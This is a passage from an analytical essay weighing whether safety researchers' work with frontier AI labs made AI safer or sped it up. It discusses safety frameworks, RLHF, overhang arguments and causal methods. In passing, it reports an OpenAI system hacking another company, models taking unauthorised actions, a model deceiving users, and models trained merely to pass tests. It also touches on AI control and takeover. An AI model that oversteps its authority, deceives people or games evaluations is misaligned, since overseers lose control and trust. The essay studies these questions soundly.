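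The contents of the frameworks roughly fit this baseline, since a company that cared only about money could have written most of the parts they share by itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, and eleven covered the security of the weights. Only eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to testing models in a way that brings out their full capabilities.

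But eight companies did include conditions for halting development, which this baseline explains less well. One commercial explanation is that such a promise costs nothing until a model triggers it. Anthropic told its customers at the launch that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt its products. It also compared the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale, which it said ultimately benefits customers. These may have been its reasons for the policy, or it may have been reassuring customers about a policy it wanted for other reasons. The method assumes that outsiders can tell which practices are profitable, and that managers agree and act accordingly. But managers often misjudge what will be profitable, and some care about more than money.

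### The equilibrium argument

In September 2026, an effective altruist extended the idea of a commercial baseline. The argument assumes that a lab spends money on safety until the last dollar earns as much as it would if spent on making models more capable. If outsiders then do some of the same safety work for free, the lab can spend less on it.

Suppose a lab wants 100 researcher-years of work on stopping its models from taking harmful actions. A charity pays for 20 of them and gives the lab the results, so the lab pays for only 80. The total is still 100, and the lab can spend the savings on capabilities. The lab also saves money when a worried researcher takes a safety job at a lower salary than an equally good but unworried one would demand. On this argument, safety work that resembles what the labs already do has roughly no effect and may do slight harm.

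More generally, if outsiders contribute an amount of work g, and the lab cuts its own work by a fraction c of that amount, the total rises by (1 − c)g. On this argument, c is close to 1 for work that labs want for commercial reasons, and close to 0 for work they would not pay for, such as research on how to verify an AI treaty. The writer allowed for some exceptions, since people who care about severe risks may do the same job better, and some labs may spend money on those risks for reasons other than profit.

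The value of c is 1 only if the outside work is a perfect substitute for the lab's own, and often it isn't. For example, a lab can't independently test its own model. If two outside researcher-years replace only one inside the lab, c is 0.5 and the charity's 20 researcher-years add 10 to the total.

The lab must also be spending as much on safety as its commercial interest justifies. The writer's main example counts against this: in the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI system hacked another AI company. By the writer's account, OpenAI's safety effort had not kept up with its models and was below the equilibrium, and companies saw much stronger reasons to invest in safety afterwards. A lab that spends too little by its own commercial standards isn't going to buy the work that outsiders offer it. So c was probably well below 1 before the incident, at least at OpenAI.

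Finally, the argument assumes that the outside work doesn't change how much safety the lab wants. In the earlier example, the lab refused to pay $2 billion for a safeguard that was worth $1 billion to it. If outside researchers found a way to provide it for $500 million, the lab would buy it. The researchers would then have caused the lab to spend more on safety, even though their work was commercially useful. An employee who convinces management that a neglected danger could ruin the company has a similar effect. So the argument is strongest for routine work that a lab has already budgeted for, and it provides no estimate of c for other work.

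The writer also claims that visible incidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. Incidents then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort falls again. If this is right, safety work that prevents a visible incident also prevents the reaction to it, and in the long run the level of safety may end up where it would have been without that work.

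The writer even thought that preventing incidents could be slightly harmful while AI systems are too weak to take over the world, because a frightening but survivable incident might lead to a treaty. Labs should therefore perhaps wait to use AI control (measures that keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to), but they would need it in place once a model could take over without it. The writer did not know when that would be and said it could be soon, which makes waiting dangerous.

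There is some evidence that companies do more about safety after incidents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their models took unauthorised actions. But safety frameworks spread without any comparable accident. When Anthropic published its policy in 2023, it judged that Claude 2 and similar models did not yet appear to pose significant risks of catastrophe, so it was acting on a forecast about later models. Incidents also prompt a response only if people can see them, and some safety work makes problems easier to see. For example, a tester who publishes evidence that a model deceived its users adds to the pressure on the lab.

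The claim that a lab would have done the safety work anyway and the claim that the work reduced public pressure on the lab can't both be fully true of the same piece of work. If the lab would have done the work anyway, the outsider's involvement changed neither the number of incidents nor the pressure. Safety work can reduce the pressure only if it prevents incidents that would otherwise have happened. An abolitionist who blames safety staff for making the public complacent is therefore conceding that the staff made the labs safer for a while.

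### Who else would have done it

People usually estimate the effect of one safety employee by comparing them with the next applicant. This assumes that the lab would have filled the post anyway, and that we know roughly who would have taken it. The first assumption fails if the lab created the post for a particular person. The comparison also leaves out the job the next applicant would have left, perhaps at a nonprofit or in government, where the main loss might have occurred.

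A replacement who cares less about severe risks may do about as well on tasks with a clear target, such as fixing a known security hole. The difference matters more in work that requires judgement. An evaluator has to choose which dangers to test for, how hard to push a model, and whether to raise an ambiguous result with management. Someone who only wants good scores might train a model until it passes the tests and leave the underlying problem in place.

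Suppose one model in five produces an ambiguous result. A worried evaluator reports nine out of ten of these results to management, and the person the company would otherwise have hired would report six out of ten. The choice of evaluator then matters for 6 models in every 100. An observer could easily watch both evaluators for a year and see no difference, although those six models may include the most dangerous ones.

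Leaving a lab job has a different effect if many people do it at once. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* considers the objection that less competent people might fill the posts if effective altruists gave them up. It replies that this shouldn't be only an individual decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at labs, it argues, a whole community might realise that it needs to restrict what the labs do.

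Suppose a lab has ten safety posts and there are fifty people qualified to fill them, forty-five of whom are worried about severe risks. If one worried employee leaves, another worried person will probably take over. If all forty-five refuse to work there, the lab can fill only five posts with qualified people. Because replacements are available, one resignation probably wouldn't do much damage to the lab's safety work, but a boycott could. Abolitionists who want a boycott have to account for that damage and show that the forty-five would achieve more outside the lab.

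If METR had never proposed responsible scaling policies, someone else might well have. Anthropic had its own plan in March 2023, and by September the British government was asking for policies. METR's page mentions a California state senator who had also discussed responsible scaling, though the senator may have got the term from METR. Without METR, Anthropic would probably still have published a framework, perhaps a few months later and with less detail about testing. The whole safety community would be much harder to replace, because Christiano and several of Anthropic's founders belonged to it.

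### What other companies did

If engagement works, labs with more of it should behave better than labs with less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had much more contact with the safety community than Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese lab DeepSeek. METR looked for nine elements in each framework, including the conditions for halting development and the security measures mentioned above.

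| Company | First framework | Elements present in December 2025, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 |
| xAI | By October 2025 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | None on METR's list | None |

The three labs with the most engagement published safety frameworks first, as reformists would predict. But the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 now include as many of the elements METR counts. METR records only whether an element is present, so a weak promise counts as much as a strong one.

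Comparing companies that have safety staff with companies that don't can overstate the staff's influence, because safety-minded people choose to work at companies that will listen to them. Suppose a receptive company would test each model for two weeks even without safety staff, and an indifferent company wouldn't test at all. The staff join the receptive company and persuade it to test for three weeks. The two companies now differ by three weeks, but the staff caused only one week of that difference. The problem is especially bad at Anthropic, because its founders were worried about AI before they hired anyone.

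A common remedy is to compare how much each lab changed. The receptive lab went from two weeks to three and the indifferent one stayed at zero, so the method gives the right answer of one week. The method assumes that both labs would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that neither reacts to the other. The second assumption is a bad one because frontier labs watch one another closely.

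Suppose labs A and B would each test for one week without engagement, and engagement raises A's testing to three weeks. The difference between the two labs then depends on how B reacts.

| B's reaction | Weeks at A | Weeks at B | Difference between the labs | True effect on both labs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| Copies A in part | 3 | 2 | 1 | +3 |
| Cuts testing to get ahead | 3 | 0 | 3 | +1 |

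The gap between careful and careless labs is largest when engagement has done the least good overall. A reformist who hopes for a race to the top should therefore expect the gap to shrink, and can't also cite a wide gap as proof that engagement works.

Companies have written reactions to their rivals into their safety frameworks. METR suggested such a clause in its 2023 proposal because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. Under its version, a lab could continue development if it found the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The lab would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

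Anthropic's original policy had a narrower exception. The company could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. In a footnote, Anthropic also refused to judge the danger of its models by comparing them with other companies' models, since a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable.

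Williams and colleagues traced how clauses tying a company's safeguards to those of its rivals changed up to October 2025. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but said it would stay more protective than the rival and would announce the change. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that line in September but kept a provision allowing weaker security when comparable public models have weaker security. Anthropic has since revised its policy again.

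Meta's clause is a but-for test. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model meets that test, because the catastrophe could occur with the other one. Williams and colleagues warn that some courts drop the but-for test when several parties contribute to a harm, so both companies could still be liable.

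The clauses don't prove that any company has lowered its safeguards because of a rival, but what a cautious lab does depends partly on what less cautious labs do. Anthropic has described an earlier decision that depended partly on what rivals had released. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

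### How much later it would have happened

Engagement may deserve credit only for the time gained, as with the researcher who brought the tests forward by a month. Suppose that without engagement Anthropic would have adopted its framework in May 2024, when sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments. It actually adopted one in September 2023, so engagement would get credit for one company having a framework eight months earlier.

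How much credit engagement deserves depends heavily on how sure we are of when the company would otherwise have acted. Perhaps there was a 75 percent chance that Anthropic would have adopted a framework in May 2024, and a 25 percent chance that it would have waited until January 2026, when a California law began to require one. The expected gain is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 27, or about 13 months, which is more than half again as long as the 8 months we would credit if we were certain of the May 2024 date.

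How much an earlier policy matters also depends on when its requirements take effect. Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In 2023 Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2, for which it already had most of the safeguards. It first activated the much stricter level 3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model required them. If Anthropic had adopted its policy in May 2024 instead, the policy would still have been in place a year before the level 3 protections were first used. The extra eight months gave Anthropic practice in testing for warning signs and more time to prepare those protections, but the strictest parts of the policy did not yet apply to any of its models during that time.

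The example's greatest weakness is its assumption that the Seoul commitments would have happened anyway. By May 2024 governments could point to three working frameworks, and the British government had already noted in October 2023 that several companies were putting the idea into practice. Without those frameworks, the companies might have signed something vaguer in Seoul or signed nothing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, nine months after the summit. That timing looks more like a response to a shared outside demand than the result of three separate employee campaigns.

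If Anthropic's early start helped to produce that demand, May 2024 is the wrong baseline, because the date would also have been different without the engagement. If Anthropic would instead have adopted its framework in February 2025, the credit for Anthropic alone rises from 8 months to 17, and engagement also deserves credit for whatever time the other companies gained. But the larger figure assumes that the first framework influenced the later ones. This is the weakest part of the argument, since the evidence for it is mostly the order in which the frameworks appeared.

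## Whether the safety community also sped the companies up

Without the safety community, which supplied several of its founders, Anthropic might not exist, and perhaps no AI would yet need a safety framework. Asking when Anthropic would otherwise have adopted one assumes that the company would have existed anyway.

An account of what the safety community achieved therefore has to include anything its members did to bring dangerous AI closer. Suppose they start a lab and then persuade it to test its models, which removes a third of the danger the lab poses. They have made the world safer than it would be if the lab ran no tests. But if nobody else would have started the lab, they have still added the remaining two thirds of that danger.

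### How the labs got started

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities at all three leading labs, usually in the name of safety. Ngo worked on DeepMind's safety team and later at OpenAI, so he knew many of the people he criticises.

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pressed for much larger language models, partly because he wanted one that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's chips. He also helped write a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academics that AGI, meaning AI that roughly matches people in all areas, was plausible.

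DeepMind had been concentrating on agents that learn in virtual worlds when Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and argued for language models. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led work on a chatbot called Sparrow that contributed to Google's Gemini. Anthropic's first paper presented its general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic's researchers built the assistant because they had none to make safe.

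In 2025 another critic from the same community argued that its members had also sped the companies up through introductions and funding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing inspired much of the early worry about AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who made the first major investment in the company. Karnofsky arranged a grant to OpenAI, and wealthy people allied with the safety community invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. The critic also argued that scaling attracted the money for more scaling. When Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, Bill Gates was the holdout until researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019.

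The evidence about who did what is good, since much of it comes from signed papers and people who were there, but it's still easy to blame the wrong person. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby lists Paul Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

The evidence about what would have happened without these people is much weaker, and the two critics disagree. The 2025 critic guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, relying on the journalist Karen Hao's conclusion that only OpenAI could have set off the rush into giant models. Ngo thinks Hao is wrong, because computing was getting cheaper for everyone. He also won't say confidently that acceleration was bad for the world, since he doesn't trust himself to reason reliably about effects on that scale.

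### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most detailed argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which abolitionists usually cite as an example of safety work that made chatbots marketable. In RLHF, developers train one model to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

Christiano did much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), about two months after ChatGPT came out. He had meant RLHF as a first step towards methods for supervising AI whose work people can't judge unaided. One of these methods is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Debate needs much of the same machinery as RLHF, and he thought researchers would learn more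 about how RLHF fails by building it than by speculating.

Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, and that companies could have got most of the benefit from supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. In the comments he wrote that ChatGPT's effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained it that way on good dialogues. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could use it as a conversational assistant and because the public hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. He later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

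Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this argument took place, thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that supervised learning would have made it much harder to control what a chatbot says, including preventing the controversial statements that had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano replied that the main problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker.

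Comparing two OpenAI models from 2022 comes close to a test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences between them. But commenters on his post pointed out that OpenAI may have changed other things too, including the data. A modest average difference could also hide a large difference in how often a model says something that embarrasses the company, which matters a lot when a company is deciding whether to release a chatbot.

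Ngo relies on a different comparison, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to versions of GPT-3 and called the results InstructGPT. The labelers they hired preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. It's hard to call a training method commercially unimportant if it can make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

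But this result doesn't quite answer Christiano's claim. Ngo adds in brackets that the losing model had received supervised training, which seems to be a misreading. Ouyang and colleagues scored the other models against a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, but they name GPT-3 itself as the model that the small one beat. Their abstract also explains that they gave InstructGPT supervised training before applying RLHF. Much of InstructGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3 could therefore come from the supervised step, which Christiano says would have been enough.

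Beth Barnes of METR has another objection, which Ngo reports in a footnote. The researchers trained InstructGPT to please labelers and then asked labelers to judge it, so its score is probably inflated. Ngo finds this plausible but says it doesn't change his point much. He's right insofar as the question is whether RLHF made a better product, because a product has to please people. The objection would matter more if customers and labelers wanted different things.

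The last piece of evidence is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for unhinged replies. Habryka, guessing from outside the company, thought Microsoft had probably trained it without RLHF, and that it showed the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that other supervised models didn't. RLHF probably did make ChatGPT more successful than supervised training alone would have, but nobody in the dispute has cleanly measured how much.

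### From a technique to a date

We can't tell from a commercial effect, even a large one, how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first called this unreasonable, but was happy to accept it once he found that Habryka was counting all AI investment. Habryka put that total at $200–500 billion for 2023, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent.

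Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher because he thought this money would be aimed at AGI more directly than most AI spending, and because he saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his estimate RLHF accounted for at least 4 to 8 weeks.

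These figures are far smaller than the 2025 critic's "few years" because Christiano and Habryka imagined removing only one product or one technique and leaving OpenAI in place. Christiano expected the public to discover how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, but OpenAI made GPT-4 too. Even if he is right that RLHF deserves little of the blame, the people who helped build OpenAI may still deserve some. He said himself that there was a stronger case that safety-minded people did harm by training language models in the first place.

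The same problem affects the claim that someone else would have developed RLHF. In ChatGPT's case, Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built it, would have done this or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. If Habryka is right, the likely replacements also belonged to the safety community, so its share of the blame stays the same.

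Habryka also complained of a double standard. Some of the people who said that RLHF would have been developed anyway had also said that their own work on it mattered because it might not have been. Both claims can be true if the work made RLHF arrive sooner, but then its benefits and costs have to be measured over the same period. Christiano admitted that the benefits had come late. He had expected the methods that build on RLHF to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. Ngo writes more harshly that the next step, to a first approximation, "never came".

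The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI that people can't easily check, replied that Ngo had counted the costs carefully but assumed the benefits were near zero. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they reason in text that people can read, which makes them easier to monitor. The commenter thought that building AI out of language models had probably helped with both. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of that to luck and doubts that anyone can evaluate such counterfactuals reliably.

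### A world without a safety movement

One effective altruist has imagined that world in detail. In this alternative history, Yudkowsky never talks to the future founders of DeepMind or OpenAI, neither lab exists, and nobody outside science fiction takes AGI seriously. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop language models as dull office software, which takes over help desks and procurement in 2025. The companies sell it without safeguards and leave customers to deal with the consequences.

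Bigger models arrive years later than they did in reality, but hardware keeps improving in the meantime. When the companies finally discover how well scaling works, they quickly spend billions of dollars on it and immediately use the resulting models in their own businesses. By 2027 AI has nearly caught up with the fastest real-world forecasts. The models are superhuman and badly misaligned, and hardly anyone is looking for signs of misalignment.

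The writer says that none of this is evidence. The story is meant as a caution against an equally fictitious one, in which removing the safety movement gives the world the same cautious companies and more time. It works as a caution, but its sudden ending also depends on events that have little to do with a safety movement, such as a pandemic-era deal that spreads the most advanced chipmaking technology to several manufacturers. Without that deal, the companies in the story might have run short of chips and had to scale up gradually.

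A commenter thought the world would have looked much more like ours, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. The commenter argued that the idea of thinking machines was already everywhere, from philosophy courses to films, and that plenty of engineers would have tried to build better chatbots. The writer replied that technology isn't predetermined, that solar power languished for decades when nobody was excited about it, and that Microsoft or Facebook might not have chosen to focus on language models.

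Google's behaviour is the best evidence on this, and it's mixed. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without any help from the safety community, and Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, by early 2022. But by Hao's account, its executives refused to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. This suggests the knowledge would have been available without OpenAI, but the willingness to spend would have come later. Google's behaviour can't show how much later, because by 2022 Google had already seen OpenAI's GPT-3.

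The size of the effect has probably changed as well. Another participant in these debates argued that safety people once did a small fraction of all AI research but a much larger fraction of the research aimed at AGI, because few others believed in AGI. Now that most of the industry does, in this view, one more recruit worried about safety should speed up progress much less. A critic replied that people who think seriously about where AI is going still show others what to build next. If the first argument is right, engagement could have a bad record on acceleration up to 2022 and still cause little acceleration today.

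### The overhang argument

The alternative history involves an overhang, which is unused capacity that lets AI improve suddenly once someone uses it. If chips keep getting better while nobody trains large models, the first company to try can make a huge leap. People at OpenAI used this possibility to argue that rapid progress now would make later progress slower and safer.

Christiano applied the argument to both public awareness and money. He thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. If companies spend only $1 billion on the training run for a transformative system, they can still increase their spending very quickly, so he would prefer a world in which such runs already cost $10 billion. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. Elsewhere he has guessed that the overhang effect outweighs all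 the extra direct safety work the community would have done if AI progress had been slower.

The argument about money depends on a limit to spending. Suppose nobody would ever pay more than $100 billion for a training run. Spending could still jump a hundredfold in a world that has reached $1 billion, but only tenfold in one that has reached $10 billion. But if early success persuades investors to raise the limit to $1 trillion, spending in the second world could also jump a hundredfold, and that world will have reached this point sooner.

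Ngo thinks something like this happened. He notes that AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped taking this argument at face value when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the overhang.

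Ngo also complains that advocates keep changing what they expect to limit AI. Each one wants to speed up one input, such as algorithms, investment or public understanding, and assumes that something else will hold AI back later. Taken together, the arguments leave nothing to hold it back. He finds the hardware version especially hard to defend now that many safety researchers, including Christiano, take seriously the idea that AI could improve its own software explosively without more chips. If it can, then chips weren't the limit, and the work that people justified by assuming they were simply brought the explosion closer. The Anthropic team leader who defended the benefits of alignment work agreed that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

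Ngo's most general objection is that the argument can't be proved wrong, because "we can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation". Whatever the labs do, someone can imagine that they prevented a later, sharper jump. This is a good reason to distrust the argument when it comes without numbers. The same objection applies equally to people who accuse the safety community of speeding the companies up, since they can always imagine a better world in which the community refused to build anything and persuaded everyone else to wait.

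An overhang claim becomes testable when its author says what is in short supply, how long it will stay that way, and how much progress should slow once companies have used up the slack. Christiano's claim about awareness does fairly well by this standard. There was a gap between what language models could do in 2022 and what most people thought they could do, and one surprise the size of ChatGPT was enough to close it. The claim about money does worse because that surprise brought in much more money.

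### Anthropic and its rivals since 2024

The charge against Anthropic rests on its conduct as well as on who founded it. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there, and quit about three months before writing to former colleagues. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says that Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier forward itself, by helping Chinese developers who train their own models on the outputs of American ones (a practice called distillation), and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

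Zarkesh is more worried about the effect on cooperation. Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors and of China. That makes it harder for them to accept an agreement to slow down. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

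The letter also credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research, safety precedents and, more recently, real sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run. Zarkesh still finds the company's overall effect hard to justify. The letter is useful testimony about how people inside Anthropic reason, from someone who helped advance its capabilities and now regrets it. It is weaker evidence of the size of the acceleration, which Zarkesh doesn't estimate.

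The three routes also need different baselines. Without Anthropic, Chinese developers could have distilled OpenAI's models instead, so Anthropic contributed only to the extent that its models were better or easier to copy. OpenAI and Google would still have competed with each other, and it is uncertain how much a third strong competitor added to that pressure. But if Anthropic was the first to show that a line of work was profitable, its rivals may have followed it sooner than they would have followed each other. The effect on cooperation is the least likely to have happened without Anthropic, because it comes from the company's own distrust. Ngo also credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, a delay that should be weighed against these effects.

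### What the extra time would have been worth

Slowing AI down helps only if people use the time. Christiano believes that the great majority of effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. He thinks losing a week of 2018 didn't do much harm, because so little work to reduce the risk was going on then.

Suppose eight years pass between the first useful chatbots and the first AI that could cause a catastrophe, and the community does one unit of preparation in each of them. Without the community's help to the labs, the chatbots would have come three years later. During those three extra years, with only weak models to study, the community would have done 0.2 units a year. If the community hadn't existed, other people would have done nothing before the chatbots and half a unit a year afterwards.

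| World | Delay to dangerous AI | Years with useful chatbots | Units of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | None | 8 | 8 |
| Community exists but doesn't help build AI | 3 years | 8 | 8.6 |
| Community exists but doesn't help build AI | 1 year | 6 | 6.6 |
| No community | 3 years | 8 | 4 |
| No community | 1 year | 6 | 3 |

In the second row the acceleration did harm, because the world lost three slow years and gained nothing in return. In the third row it did good, because an overhang lets AI catch up by two years. More generally, let s be the number of years by which chatbots would have been delayed, k the fraction of that delay that later catching up would cancel, and a the value of an early year relative to a later one. By not helping, the community would have gained s early years and lost ks later ones, for a net gain of s(a − k). Acceleration was therefore harmful if a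 is greater than k.

Christiano thinks k is large and a is small, so he concludes the acceleration did little harm or some good. Someone who thinks early years are good for building scientific understanding, or for passing laws before the companies grow powerful, will choose a much higher value for a. If a is 0.8, the third row comes to 8.4 units and the acceleration was harmful even with the overhang. Most of the argument about RLHF is over the length of the delay, which changes the size of the answer but not its sign.

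The length matters a great deal in the last two rows, where there is no safety community. If preparation went at half speed, dangerous AI would have to arrive 11 years later to make up for the community's absence. So an abolitionist can much more easily argue that safety people should have stayed out of the labs than that nobody should ever have raised the alarm.

The second row also assumes that outsiders would prepare as well as the insiders did. If they managed only 0.8 units a year once they had chatbots to study, the total would fall from 8.6 to 7, and helping to build the labs would give the higher total even though it left the world three fewer years to prepare.

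## Telling the pressure of regulators from that of insiders

When lawmakers and a lab's safety staff press for the same change, it is harder to estimate what the lab would have done without the staff. In 2026 OpenAI went from resisting state regulation of AI to supporting some of it. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group.

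*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports three explanations for OpenAI's new attitude. Researchers and other employees say they helped push the company into it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the labs said executives were adapting to a political backlash and wanted to shape the rules now that some regulation looked inevitable. All three explanations could be partly right, but the researchers and the spokesperson each have an obvious reason to prefer their own.

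### Causes that arrive together

Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that the two go together even if one has no effect on the other. For example, a lab that expects a new law may both hire safety advisers and adopt safeguards to prepare for it.

Suppose labs make twenty decisions about whether to adopt a safeguard, ten while a law is looming and ten while none is. When a law looms, labs adopt the safeguard 80 percent of the time and have safety advisers in eight of the ten cases. When none looms, they adopt it 20 percent of the time and have advisers in two of the ten. The advisers influence none of these decisions. But labs with advisers will adopt the safeguard 68 percent of the time, on average, and labs without them only 32 percent, so the advisers will look very effective.

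The usual remedy is to compare decisions that labs made under the same legal threat, which in this example correctly shows no effect. But nobody can measure how much regulation a chief executive expected in a given month. Also, if a lab's staff helped bring about a law by warning legislators, comparing only labs that face that law leaves out part of what the staff achieved.

Insiders also try to bring about laws. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They explained that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Insiders also supply material for laws. Legislators who wanted to require safety frameworks could copy the components from policies that METR and the labs had already written.

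The threat of a law helps insiders, because an employee who wants more testing can tell a reluctant manager that the lab will soon have to do it anyway. According to Curi, one OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, so staff can also weaken a company's resistance to a law.

When two causes strengthen each other, the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Suppose a lab has a 10 percent chance of adopting outside testing if nobody presses it, 20 percent if only its staff do, 30 percent if only a law looms, and 80 percent if both do. The staff add 10 percentage points when no law is in prospect and 50 when one is. Someone who studies a quiet year will conclude that the staff hardly matter, and someone who studies a year of hearings will conclude that they matter enormously. (Shapley values would give the staff 30 of the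 70 points and the law 40.)

### Four tests for a causal story

With so few labs to compare, an investigator can instead look closely at how one lab reached one decision, a method political scientists call process tracing. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes four tests of evidence, based on whether a causal explanation requires the evidence and whether a rival explanation could account for it just as well.

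| Test | Does the story need this evidence? | Could a rival story explain it? | If we find it | If we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | Easily | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | Yes | Easily | The story survives | The story fails |
| Smoking gun | No | Hardly | Strong confirmation | Slight doubt |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Hardly | The story wins and its rivals fail | The story fails |

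In practice, little evidence is this clear-cut. Finding a document can't be a strict hoop test if someone might have lost it or never written it.

If a lab let outsiders test its models, a staff petition from the same spring is weak evidence that safety staff persuaded the lab to do so. Worried staff also write petitions when management has already made up its mind, or when a legislature has drawn attention to the subject.

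The timing of a decision can rule out the claim that staff pressure caused it, but cannot confirm that claim (a hoop test). The staff must have raised the idea before management adopted it. If the board approved the tests in February, a proposal the staff first made in March cannot explain the approval. A proposal made in January could explain it, but the lab might instead have been preparing for a law.

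A smoking gun of insider pressure would be an email in which an executive writes that the lawyers expect no law, that the tests will cost money, and that the lab will run them because the safety team would otherwise resign. The absence of such an email would prove little, since executives settle many of these decisions in conversation.

Doubly decisive evidence is rare. An example might be a complete set of board minutes, written before anyone had a motive to alter the record, that listed every reason the directors considered. The minutes would establish that insiders had swayed the board if they covered the staff's arguments at length and showed the directors dismissing the prospect of a law, or that regulators had if they contained only the lawyers' advice.

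Public statements need more care because companies, campaigners and officials all like to take credit. A lab looks better if it acted on principle than if an official forced it to act. A statement is therefore stronger evidence when it credits someone else, particularly an opponent. Even conclusive evidence of who influenced a lab doesn't show how much difference they made.

### OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

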